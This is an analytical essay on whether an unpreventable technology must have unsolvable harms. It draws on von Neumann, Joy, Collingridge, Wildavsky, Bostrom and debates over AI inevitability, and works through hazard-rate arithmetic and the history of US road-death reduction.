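# Whether a Technology That Cannot Be Stopped Must Have Harms That Cannot Be Solved

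## Two separate questions about a dangerous technology

Some technologies bring serious dangers along with their benefits, and arguments over what to do about them tend to confuse whether anyone can prevent the technology with whether anyone can solve the harms it causes. People often conclude that nobody can do anything about the harms because nobody can stop the technology, or that somebody must stop the technology because its harms have no solution. Each conclusion needs premises that its supporters seldom state. The current dispute over advanced AI often takes this form, but the underlying disagreement is at least seventy years old.

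### Von Neumann and Joy

In June 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* magazine, that the world was running out of room. He had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that for two centuries industrial countries had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining it into larger political units. He thought this was becoming impossible because the newest technologies had global effects. His main example was nuclear weapons, and another was deliberate control of the climate, which he expected within a few decades.

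Von Neumann considered banning particular technologies and called the idea a "pseudosolution". The branches of science and technology are so interdependent that, in the long run, holding back any one of them would require ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related for anyone to separate them. Governments had tried to do so with military secrets, and he thought they had succeeded for perhaps five years. A ban would have to last much longer. It would also have to hold everywhere, since a country that broke it could gain a military advantage. He thought that only a world authority could enforce such a ban, and that a world able to create that authority would already have settled its international problems. He gave most weight to a cultural reason, which was that industrial civilisation would not accept the restraint unless the disasters it was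 meant to prevent had already happened.

John von Neumann thought abolishing war was a better answer than abolishing technologies, but he doubted that the revulsion people felt after 1945 would last. People would instead have to make a long series of small, correct decisions, day by day or year by year. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he thought only relative safety was possible.

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in *Wired* magazine, started from much the same fear but reached the opposite conclusion. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules). Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so a single release could become many. Their users would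 not need the rare materials or large plants that building nuclear weapons had required. Knowledge alone might be enough for a small group, or one person, to cause mass destruction.

Joy then asked whether defences could keep up. His first example was the Reagan administration's proposed shield against Soviet missiles. He cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a local defence might stop all but a few percent of missiles, at vast expense, but that a national one was nonsense. For nanotechnology, Eric Drexler, whose books had introduced Joy to the field, had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would attack dangerous self-copying devices. Joy objected that nothing could keep it from attacking the biosphere itself, much as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He expected defences against genetic engineering and robotics to come too late or to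 be as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that people would have to give up the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

Joy also believed that people could manage it. The United States had abandoned the development of biological weapons on its own, without conditions. By Joy's account, it did so because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so creating them would eventually arm terrorists and hostile states. Treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy admitted that inspectors would have a harder job with the new technologies, but he judged the problem difficult rather than unsolvable. In 1945 the military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, and radioactivity was easy to measure. But companies were developing the new technologies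 for the market, and inspecting them would intrude on trade secrets and personal privacy on a scale that no treaty had attempted.

Von Neumann and Joy reached different conclusions, but both saw that useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate. Von Neumann thought this would defeat any ban, while Joy thought it determined how much inspection a ban would need. They disagreed more about mistakes. A long series of small decisions keeps people safe only if they survive the wrong ones, and Joy believed that some accidents with self-copying devices would leave no chance to correct anything.

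Both also argued by elimination. Von Neumann rejected bans and concluded that we must rely on daily judgment, while Joy rejected defences and concluded that we must give up some technologies. Ruling out one course does not show that the other works, and both men offered little separate evidence for the course they chose. Von Neumann pointed to humanity's record of coming through earlier upheavals "after varying amounts of trouble", and Joy pointed to the weapons treaties.

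### Four combinations

Because the two questions are separate, their answers can combine in four ways.

| | People can solve its harms | Nobody has yet solved its harms |
|---|---|---|
| **People can prevent it** | Home fireworks: a town can ban them, or can limit their strength and who may buy them | Lead paint: a country can ban it, and no way of using it indoors is safe for small children |
| **Nobody can prevent it** | Fire in the home: nobody can abolish it, but alarms, building rules and fire brigades keep deaths low | Antibiotics: no country will give them up, and their use breeds resistant bacteria |

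Fire is a useful case because people have lived with it for so long. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* gives US death rates of about one per 100,000 people a year from fires and 840 from all causes. Anyone who infers that a technology's harms cannot be solved because nobody can stop it has overlooked cases like this one. Antibiotics are a difficult case for the opposite inference. Joy himself thought that resistant bacteria might be the biggest unintended consequence of a technology so far, yet he did not propose giving up antibiotics.

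A technology can move from one box of the table to another. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap and simple method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Whether a method is a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. The order of inventions also matters, for instance whether a working missile shield comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles. But Nielsen thinks some recipes may be "dominant", meaning they would be extremely difficult to defend against in any surroundings. For the worst of these, he thinks the only likely protection is to suppress the branches of science and technology that lead to them.

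Here, a technology is *inevitable* if it will exist whatever any person or state does. A claim of inevitability needs a date, such as "within ten years", because a claim that something will exist "some day" can never turn out false. The date also matters to Joy's position, since he thought that dangerous ideas could not be taken back once they were out, but that in 2000 there was still a little time to keep them from getting out. *Prevention* means keeping a technology from existing, or at least from being used at all.

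A harm is *solved* when people have reduced it to a level that their societies accept and have kept it there. That level need not be zero, as the fire deaths show. A harm is merely *contained* when it has not happened, or has stayed limited, but the means of causing it remain. For example, a locked cabinet may have kept children from swallowing the sleeping pills inside, but somebody may one day forget to lock it.

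*Continuing safety* is the work of finding, correcting and monitoring harms for as long as a technology is in use. For fire, this includes testing alarms, inspecting buildings and revising the building rules after a bad fire. Von Neumann's "day-to-day judgment" is an early version of this idea. *Resilience* is a society's ability to absorb a failure, limit the damage and recover. A town with good building rules but no fire brigade would have plenty of continuing safety but little resilience.

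### Collingridge's dilemma

The answers to both questions also change as a technology ages. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviewed later work on it. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" because other technologies depend on the new one and have to be changed along with it.

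*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could have changed its design and use without much trouble, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, the car was very hard to change.

British parliamentary records from those years fit his account. In July 1906, one member asked the government about the danger to health and the damage to property from the dust that motor cars raised (Hansard 1906). Two years later, Harold Cox asked whether the government would consider banning from public roads any vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on level ground (Hansard 1908). He complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces. Such a rule would have changed the car profoundly at a time when few people depended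 on one, but dust and damaged roads were weak grounds for so large a step.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to remove the dilemma. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, which he called *corrigible*. If such a decision is wrong, people find out quickly and at little expense, and the mistake does little harm before they correct it. Genus and Stirling list related advice in his work, such as keeping several technical options open so that nobody has to rely on one. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

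All of this costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy's main objection was about that cost. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, then nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so developers who took Collingridge's advice would not have known how much to spend on corrigibility. Croy also thought that the dilemma leaves out the cases between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car of 1990 was in some sense a new technology, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. He made the more modest recommendation that developers include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. If Croy is right, the dilemma varies in severity and is worst for technologies unlike anything people have used before.

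The dilemma implies that a technology is easiest to stop when there is the least evidence for stopping it. Choices that can be corrected later do not change this, but they give people a better chance of solving the harms once it is too late to prevent the technology.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how people should protect themselves when they know so little in advance. He contrasted two strategies. Under *anticipation*, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Under *resilience*, people cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear, and learn from the experience. In his medical examples, a government that forbids the sale of certain drugs is practising anticipation, and an industry that can create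 new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

Anticipation requires knowing what will go wrong, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky call these requirements "often impossibly" large. Resilience requires less foresight but more general resources (wealth, knowledge, organisation, communications) that people can apply to unexpected problems. People also need practice, which in Wildavsky's view comes from trial and error in small doses.

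Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Otherwise he leaned towards resilience, because a preventive measure can do harm of its own and can deprive people of the benefits of something they never got to try. He wanted regulators to judge by net benefit and stop asking for zero harm.

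The long fall in death rates is part of the case for this view. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that pneumonia and influenza killed 184 of every 100,000 Americans each year at the start of the twentieth century and 22 in 2003, while new technologies and hazards kept appearing. The decline is good evidence that life became safer, but much weaker evidence that trial and error was the reason. Short thought governments deserved part of the credit because they monitored public health more actively than Wildavsky's preferences seem to allow. Short also questioned whether trial and error is fair, since the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who made it, a problem that total death rates don't show.

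Wildavsky accepted that resilience has limits. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, considered a society that believes the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Such a society, they wrote, would need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". If Joy was right about self-copying devices, they pose difficulties of that kind, and trial and error would be the wrong way to learn about them.

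## The argument from inevitability, step by step

People who have given up on solving a technology's harms often start from the claim that nobody could have stopped the technology. There is evidence for this, but most of it supports a narrower claim than inevitability.

### Why people call technologies inevitable

The oldest evidence is that inventors keep reaching the same result independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases, including the discovery of sunspots by four astronomers in 1611 and of oxygen by Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley in 1774. The two sociologists concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. The sociologist Robert Merton later added a condition in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable"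 when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are also paying attention to the problem. That attention is partly a matter of choice, since governments and companies decide what research to pay for.

A list of coincidences shows that independent discovery happens, but not how often. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, in New Things Under the Sun, collects attempts to measure it. When a sociologist surveyed 1,947 scientists in 1966, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins. For US patents the figure was only about 0.02%. Clancy then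 supposed that after a scientist drops an idea, somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year. At that rate, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years.

Most of the work behind these averages is minor, and important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery were 10%, Clancy's illustrative figure, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years would drop to 12%. He concludes that the main trunk of technical knowledge is robust, but not the positions of its branches. Claims of inevitability are therefore most believable for technologies whose value is obvious in advance.

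In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general form of the idea, which he called the "technological completion conjecture". According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture would be false if some capability stayed out of reach after unlimited effort, or if people could develop one but never did. It includes no date, and it concerns capabilities, not particular machines. Bostrom added that people may never use a capability they have, and that the results may depend on the order in which capabilities arrive.

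*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a much bolder version of the argument. Its writers founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. They expect people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions, as well as the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigated farming, currency and standing armies after more than 10,000 years of separation. They discount nuclear power as an exception because countries could restrict it while coal and gas did the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. They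 argue that the relevant cases are technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, such as nuclear weapons. They put AI in that class and conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI company, argues in *Technocalvinism* that the claim cannot be tested, because its defenders can explain away any technology that people could have built but did not by deciding afterwards that it offered no decisive advantage. He also gives the counterexample of people in ancient Mexico, who put wheels on toys but never built carts, although their Maya neighbours had long, paved roads.

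Other critics emphasise individuals. *Human agency at stake* summarises, and partly disputes, a reply to Mechanize which holds that a few people and events have far more influence on history than the rest, so societies take different paths through the possible technologies. A standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. Petrov may have affected whether anyone used nuclear weapons that year, but the weapons already existed. His case is therefore a good objection to the idea that their invention fixed what happened next, but a poor one to the claim that people were bound to invent them.

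Most of these claims are vaguest about the date. In *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task), Borretti points out that "inevitable" covers the entire future. Over a million years almost anything will happen, including human extinction. People go from saying that machines will eventually surpass us to saying that we may as well build them now. He compares this to reasoning that someone who will die some day might as well die today.

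Borretti suggests saying "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, and he denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. By his count, only two companies are really at the frontier, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The few people who can do the work keep moving between the same employers. These facts make the technology easier to stop today than if a lone genius could build it on a laptop. They are weaker evidence about later decades, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability may fall.

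### The missing premise

Suppose that a technology really is inevitable by some date. The argument that its harms have no solution then runs as follows.

1. By that date the technology will exist, whatever any person or state does.
2. The technology can cause serious harm.
3. Therefore nobody can solve the harm.

Fire meets both premises, and people have largely solved its harms, so the conclusion does not follow. The argument needs at least one more premise, and there are three likely candidates:

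- (a) The harm is a fixed property of the technology.
- (b) The competition that defeats a ban also defeats safety measures.
- (c) The first failure is final, so nobody can learn from it.

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, supply none of these. They even concede that people may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can forgo it altogether. That concession allows nearly everything safety regulators do.

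### Whether the harm comes with the technology

The sociologist Charles Perrow came close to defending the idea that harm is built into some technologies. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow looked for two features in a system. One was complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The other was tight coupling, where steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. In a system with both features, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident, even if everyone does their job. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, not because they are common. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact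 with the rest.

Perrow gave a reason to expect accidents, but even if he was right, the damage from an accident depends on other things. At Three Mile Island, about half of the reactor core melted, yet very little of the dangerous radioactive material escaped the containment building. Engineers can also make a system less complex or less tightly coupled, for instance by adding time between steps. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but he thought societies should keep chemical plants and air traffic and make them safer.

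A technology's danger also depends on what else people build around it, as Nielsen argued about pathogens and missile shields. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a Cold War example. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans strongly favored striking the Soviet arsenal first in any crisis. Missile submarines then made it practically impossible for an attacker to destroy all of the other side's weapons at once, so both countries had less reason to strike first, even though their warheads were as destructive as ever.

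### Why bans fail more easily than safety measures

Competition has defeated some bans, and Barnett and colleagues list examples. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the effort collapsed within five years. Safety measures may seem bound to fail too, because a careful company or country pays for precautions that a careless rival skips.

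Whether they do depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which are benefits people share whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer considered two other rules. With a *weakest-link* good, everyone gets the smallest amount anyone contributed, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. With a *best-shot* good, everyone gets the largest amount, as when several teams look for a cure and only one has to find it.

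A ban meant to keep a technology from existing anywhere is a weakest-link good, because it fails if even one country builds the technology. If twenty countries could build it, and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping its promise not to, the chance that all twenty keep their promises is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the same twenty countries each try to develop a vaccine against the harm, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Many other safety measures work with partial adoption. For example, a smoke alarm protects the family that installs it even if the neighbours don't have one.

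Not all of Hirshleifer's results favour safety measures, however. He found that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and underprovide best-shot goods more. If my link of the chain fails, everyone suffers, including me, so I have a reason to look after it. But if any one of twenty countries could pay for a vaccine, each may wait for another to do it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments.

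These results are consistent with the weakness of bans when the parties want different things. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, each party weighs the value it gets from a reliable computer system against the cost of its own effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the system's reliability, since nobody benefits from doing more than that party does. If effort adds up, or if only the best effort counts, the party with the most to gain does the work and everyone else rides free. When the parties are identical, the weakest-link outcome is as good as anything they could have agreed on. When their costs differ, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have less to gain per unit of cost than anyone already in the system.

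A ban could hold among countries with similar fears. If it must also bind a country that fears the technology less or wants it more, it depends on that country's commitment. A vaccine doesn't require such an agreement, because one willing government can fund it.

Some safety measures are themselves weakest-link goods. If an engineered pathogen could spread around the world, everyone's protection against its escape depends on the least careful laboratory that holds it. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) also describes intermediate cases, called "weaker-link" goods, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still help.

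Where safety does depend on the least careful party, premise (b) may be true unless somebody can change the incentives. Varian shows that a court could do this by setting a standard of due care and making anyone who falls short pay for the failure. That works for companies under one legal system but is much harder for rival countries, which seldom accept a court with that kind of power over them.

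Competitors may skip precautions even when all of them would prefer to be careful. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Competitors are most likely to skip safety measures that take a lot of time, and many measures do not.

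### Failures that leave no second chance

Bostrom's paper is mostly about technologies for which one failure, or a few in a row, would be disastrous. In his main thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any inventive science student could soon work out the method, and some people would use it.

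His *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they change how the world is organised. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The existing order, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly.

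The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and governments would have time to respond. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years. Society could therefore learn by trial and error in the nuclear case, but not in the pathogen case.

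Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed. Much stronger preventive policing or global governance could keep the world stable, though he thinks guarding against some dangers would require real-time surveillance of everybody. A period of vulnerability can also end once people can afford technology that stops the attacks from doing unacceptable damage. The world stays vulnerable permanently only if no such protection is possible and people never lose the dangerous technology.

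Nielsen's "dominant" recipes for ruin are those that are nearly impossible to protect against. A cheap way to make a large black hole would be one, and Nielsen considers it logically possible but implausible. He takes self-copying machines more seriously because something similar has happened on Earth at least twice, with the origin of life and with the rise of organisms that filled the atmosphere with oxygen. He expects people to discover recipes for ruin under present institutions, but he calls this an opinion and does not argue for it in detail.

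The argument from inevitability nearly works for a dominant recipe. If people will find and use the recipe by a certain date whatever anyone does, and no defence is possible, then the harm will come. But the first premise must now be true of the recipe itself. The evidence from simultaneous inventions suggests that people will go on developing biology, but it falls far short of showing that somebody will find and use one particular method of ending civilisation.

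### How a yearly risk adds up

An unrecoverable failure may never happen. To get from "the first failure is final" to "disaster is certain", people usually add that the technology will be around forever and that anything with some chance of happening will eventually happen. The second claim holds only under some conditions.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a disaster happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Call the rate in the first year h₁, in the second year h₂, and so on. The chance of getting through n years without the disaster is

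(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

If the chance of disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of disaster is therefore about 63% over a century and more than 99% over 500 years.

Now suppose the rate starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year, to 0.95% in the second year and 0.9025% in the third. For small rates, the chance of avoiding the disaster forever is close to e^(−S), where S is the sum of all the yearly rates. Even over infinitely many years, S is only 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2, so the chance of never having the disaster is about 82% and the chance of ever having it is about 18%.

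The outcome depends heavily on how the rate falls. In each row of this table the rate starts at 1%.

| How the yearly rate changes | Disaster within 100 years | Disaster ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls by 1% of itself each year | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by 5% of itself each year | 18% | 18% |
| Falls by 5% of itself each year until it reaches 0.1%, then stays there | 21% | Certain |
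| Is 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on) | 5% | Certain, but with even odds only after about 10³⁰ years |

As long as no single year's rate reaches 100%, disaster is certain in the long run only if the yearly rates add up to infinity. A rate that falls and then levels off above zero meets that condition. So does the rate in the last row, which keeps falling, but too slowly for the sum to stay finite. The 10³⁰ years in that row is far longer than the age of the universe, so "certain in the long run" may mean little unless the claim comes with a date, which a claim about invention needs too.

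Continuing safety would have to bring the rate down, but nothing guarantees that the rate will fall smoothly or at all. It can rise as more people gain access. If a million people could cause the disaster, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly rate would be nearly 10%. Finality makes the rate harder to reduce, since people can learn only from near misses and small-scale tests. The rate is also hard to know, and estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war, for instance, differ widely.

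### Choosing the order

Even if people cannot decide whether a technology will exist, they may still influence what exists before it. Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defensive ones.

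The hazard calculation gives a rough idea of how much a delay could help. Suppose the technology whose yearly risk of disaster starts at 1% and falls by 5% of itself each year arrives ten years later, and people spend those years on protective work that reduces the risk just as quickly. The yearly risk on arrival is then about 0.6%, and the chance of ever having a disaster falls from 18% to about 11%. If people can learn only from using the technology, the chance stays at 18% and the risk just starts ten years later. The objection by the founders of Mechanize that barriers "only delay the inevitable" therefore has force only if nobody makes good use of the delay.

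Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had funded them for years. This is good evidence that people can speed up a technology, but weaker evidence that they can do so in time, because the cleaner technology arrived long after the harmful one, when much of the warming had already happened. His other examples, the Moon landings and the AI industry, also show that people can speed up development, but neither involved a protective technology.

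It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom writes that underground silos in the Cold War could protect one side's missiles from a first strike, making that side feel safer. But enough missiles in silos would also let that side attack first, which threatened the other. Submarines worked better because they were hard to destroy. People choosing an order in advance face Collingridge's difficulty again, because they have to make judgments like this with little evidence.

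### The opposite mistakes

Some people reason just as badly in the hopeful direction. They often argue that humanity will cope because it always has. Von Neumann took some comfort from this record, and Nielsen agrees that people have done surprisingly well so far, since violence has declined over the past few centuries even as technology gave individuals more power. He attributes this to institutions and to people learning to cooperate. If he is right, the record is a reason to maintain those institutions rather than assume we will be safe without effort.

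A good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The chance of getting through eighty years without disaster is about 45% at a hazard rate of 1% a year, and about 92% at 0.1%. Eighty years without disaster therefore only roughly doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. And if nobody would survive the disaster, anyone able to look back will find a clean record, however high the risk was.

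Bostrom thinks luck explains much of the record. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom points out that it was fortunate the physicists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about igniting the atmosphere.

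A different mistake is to think that because a technology is coming, a solution must exist. Borretti finds this among people who work on AI safety. They expect superintelligence whatever happens, so they assume that there is a narrow path to a good outcome and start looking for it. He admits that looking is probably rational for anyone who thinks the alternative is certain death, but that does not show that such a path exists. His example is the proposal that governments tax an automated economy and pay everyone an income. He asks why a state would keep paying people whose work it no longer needs and who could no longer strike or rebel, and he thinks that talk of laws and institutions does not answer this. He may be too quick to conclude that the problem has no solution, since he considers the state's incentives but very few of the institutions that might restrain it.

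From there Borretti concludes that people must prevent superintelligence. An unsolvable harm makes prevention more valuable but no easier, so the conclusion also depends on prevention being possible. Borretti has separate grounds for thinking it is, which are the small number of companies involved and the enormous sums they need. A summary that leaves those grounds out can make the argument sound as though a technology must be stoppable because its harm is unsolvable.

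In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, the harm is as bad as any that Joy feared, and a ban is close to hopeless. The government would have to shut university physics departments without telling anyone why, and dismissed physicists would guess at the reason until some of them got it right. After the first cities had burned, the government might confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. People would still have to make decisions, such as whether to leave the cities, that would affect how many of them survived.

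## How road deaths were reduced

Road deaths are a good test of whether harm is a fixed property of a technology, because hardly anyone expects people to give up cars. The harm did not stay constant in the United States, where a mile of driving is about a twentieth as deadly as it was a century ago.

The table's figures up to 2024 come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). The 2025 death count comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The agency puts the 2025 fatality rate at 1.10, the second lowest since its records began in 1975.

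| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026 and a fatality rate of 1.02, down from 1.05 a year earlier.

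Although the death rate per mile has fallen, the number of deaths rose until 1972 and is still twice what it was in 1923, because Americans now drive almost 39 times as many miles. At the 1923 rate, their driving in 2024 would have killed about 690,000 people. Deaths per head have fallen less than deaths per mile, from a peak of 30.8 per 100,000 people in 1937 to 13.4 in 2023, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. The early mileage figures are rough (the council's rate per mile for 1923 is 18.65, not 21.02), but on either figure the rate has fallen by more than 90%.

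The gains can also reverse. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles, but road deaths rose 7%. The cars on the road were nearly the same as the year before, so the most likely explanation is that people drove differently. Smart Cities Dive (2026) cites research in which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety pointed to speeding, distraction and aggressive driving. Deaths did not return to roughly their 2019 level until 2025.

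### From careless drivers to energy

For the first half of the twentieth century, most people blamed crashes on bad luck or bad driving. *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a period when many public health officials believed that accidents were unpredictable and therefore impossible to study scientifically. Safety campaigners had a slogan from 1923, "education, engineering and enforcement", but no theory of how any of the three reduced injuries.

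In 1942 Hugh De Haven, a researcher at Cornell, published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, some of them almost unhurt. Their injuries depended on how their bodies had stopped and over what distance. The psychologist James Gibson later stated the general rule that only some exchange of energy can injure a living thing. In a car crash, this is the energy of motion.

This was useful because a person who stops over a longer distance decelerates less. The average deceleration from speed v over a distance d is v² ÷ 2d. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), someone whose chest stops within 5 cm against a steering column undergoes about 200 times the acceleration of gravity. If the driver makes the same mistake at the same speed, but a belt and a crumpling car body stretch the stop over 50 cm, the figure is about 20, which a healthy adult can usually survive.

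William Haddon, a physician and engineer who became the first head of the federal road safety agency in 1966, built a theory of prevention on this idea. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), he credited De Haven with showing that most people who died inside vehicles would have lived if the vehicles had protected them properly. He thought carmakers had used the emphasis on bad drivers to avoid providing that protection. He compared this emphasis to fighting polio by closing swimming pools to keep children away from the virus instead of vaccinating them.

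Haddon called a measure "active" if people must keep doing something for it to work, and "passive" if it protects them even if they do nothing. A seat belt is active and a padded dashboard is passive. He thought that public health agencies had consistently succeeded more with passive measures, and wanted governments to prioritize them.

### Haddon's matrix for one crash

Haddon also divided every injury into what happens before, during and after the event, and into factors belonging to the person, the vehicle and the surroundings, which gives a grid of nine boxes usually called the Haddon matrix. Suppose a tired driver takes a bend too fast on a wet country road at night and hits a tree. The matrix for his crash might look like this.

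| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | He has been drinking and has slept four hours | The tyres are worn | The bend is sharp and unlit, and the speed limit is too high for it |
| **During** | He is not wearing his seat belt | The steering column is rigid and there is no airbag | The tree stands two metres from the road, with no guard rail |
| **After** | He is seventy and heals slowly | The fuel tank leaks | The nearest ambulance is forty minutes away |

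Drinking and speeding caused this crash, and a police officer writing it up in 1950 would probably have recorded both. But a guard rail, a seat belt, a collapsible steering column or a quicker ambulance might have saved the driver's life even if he had behaved the same way.

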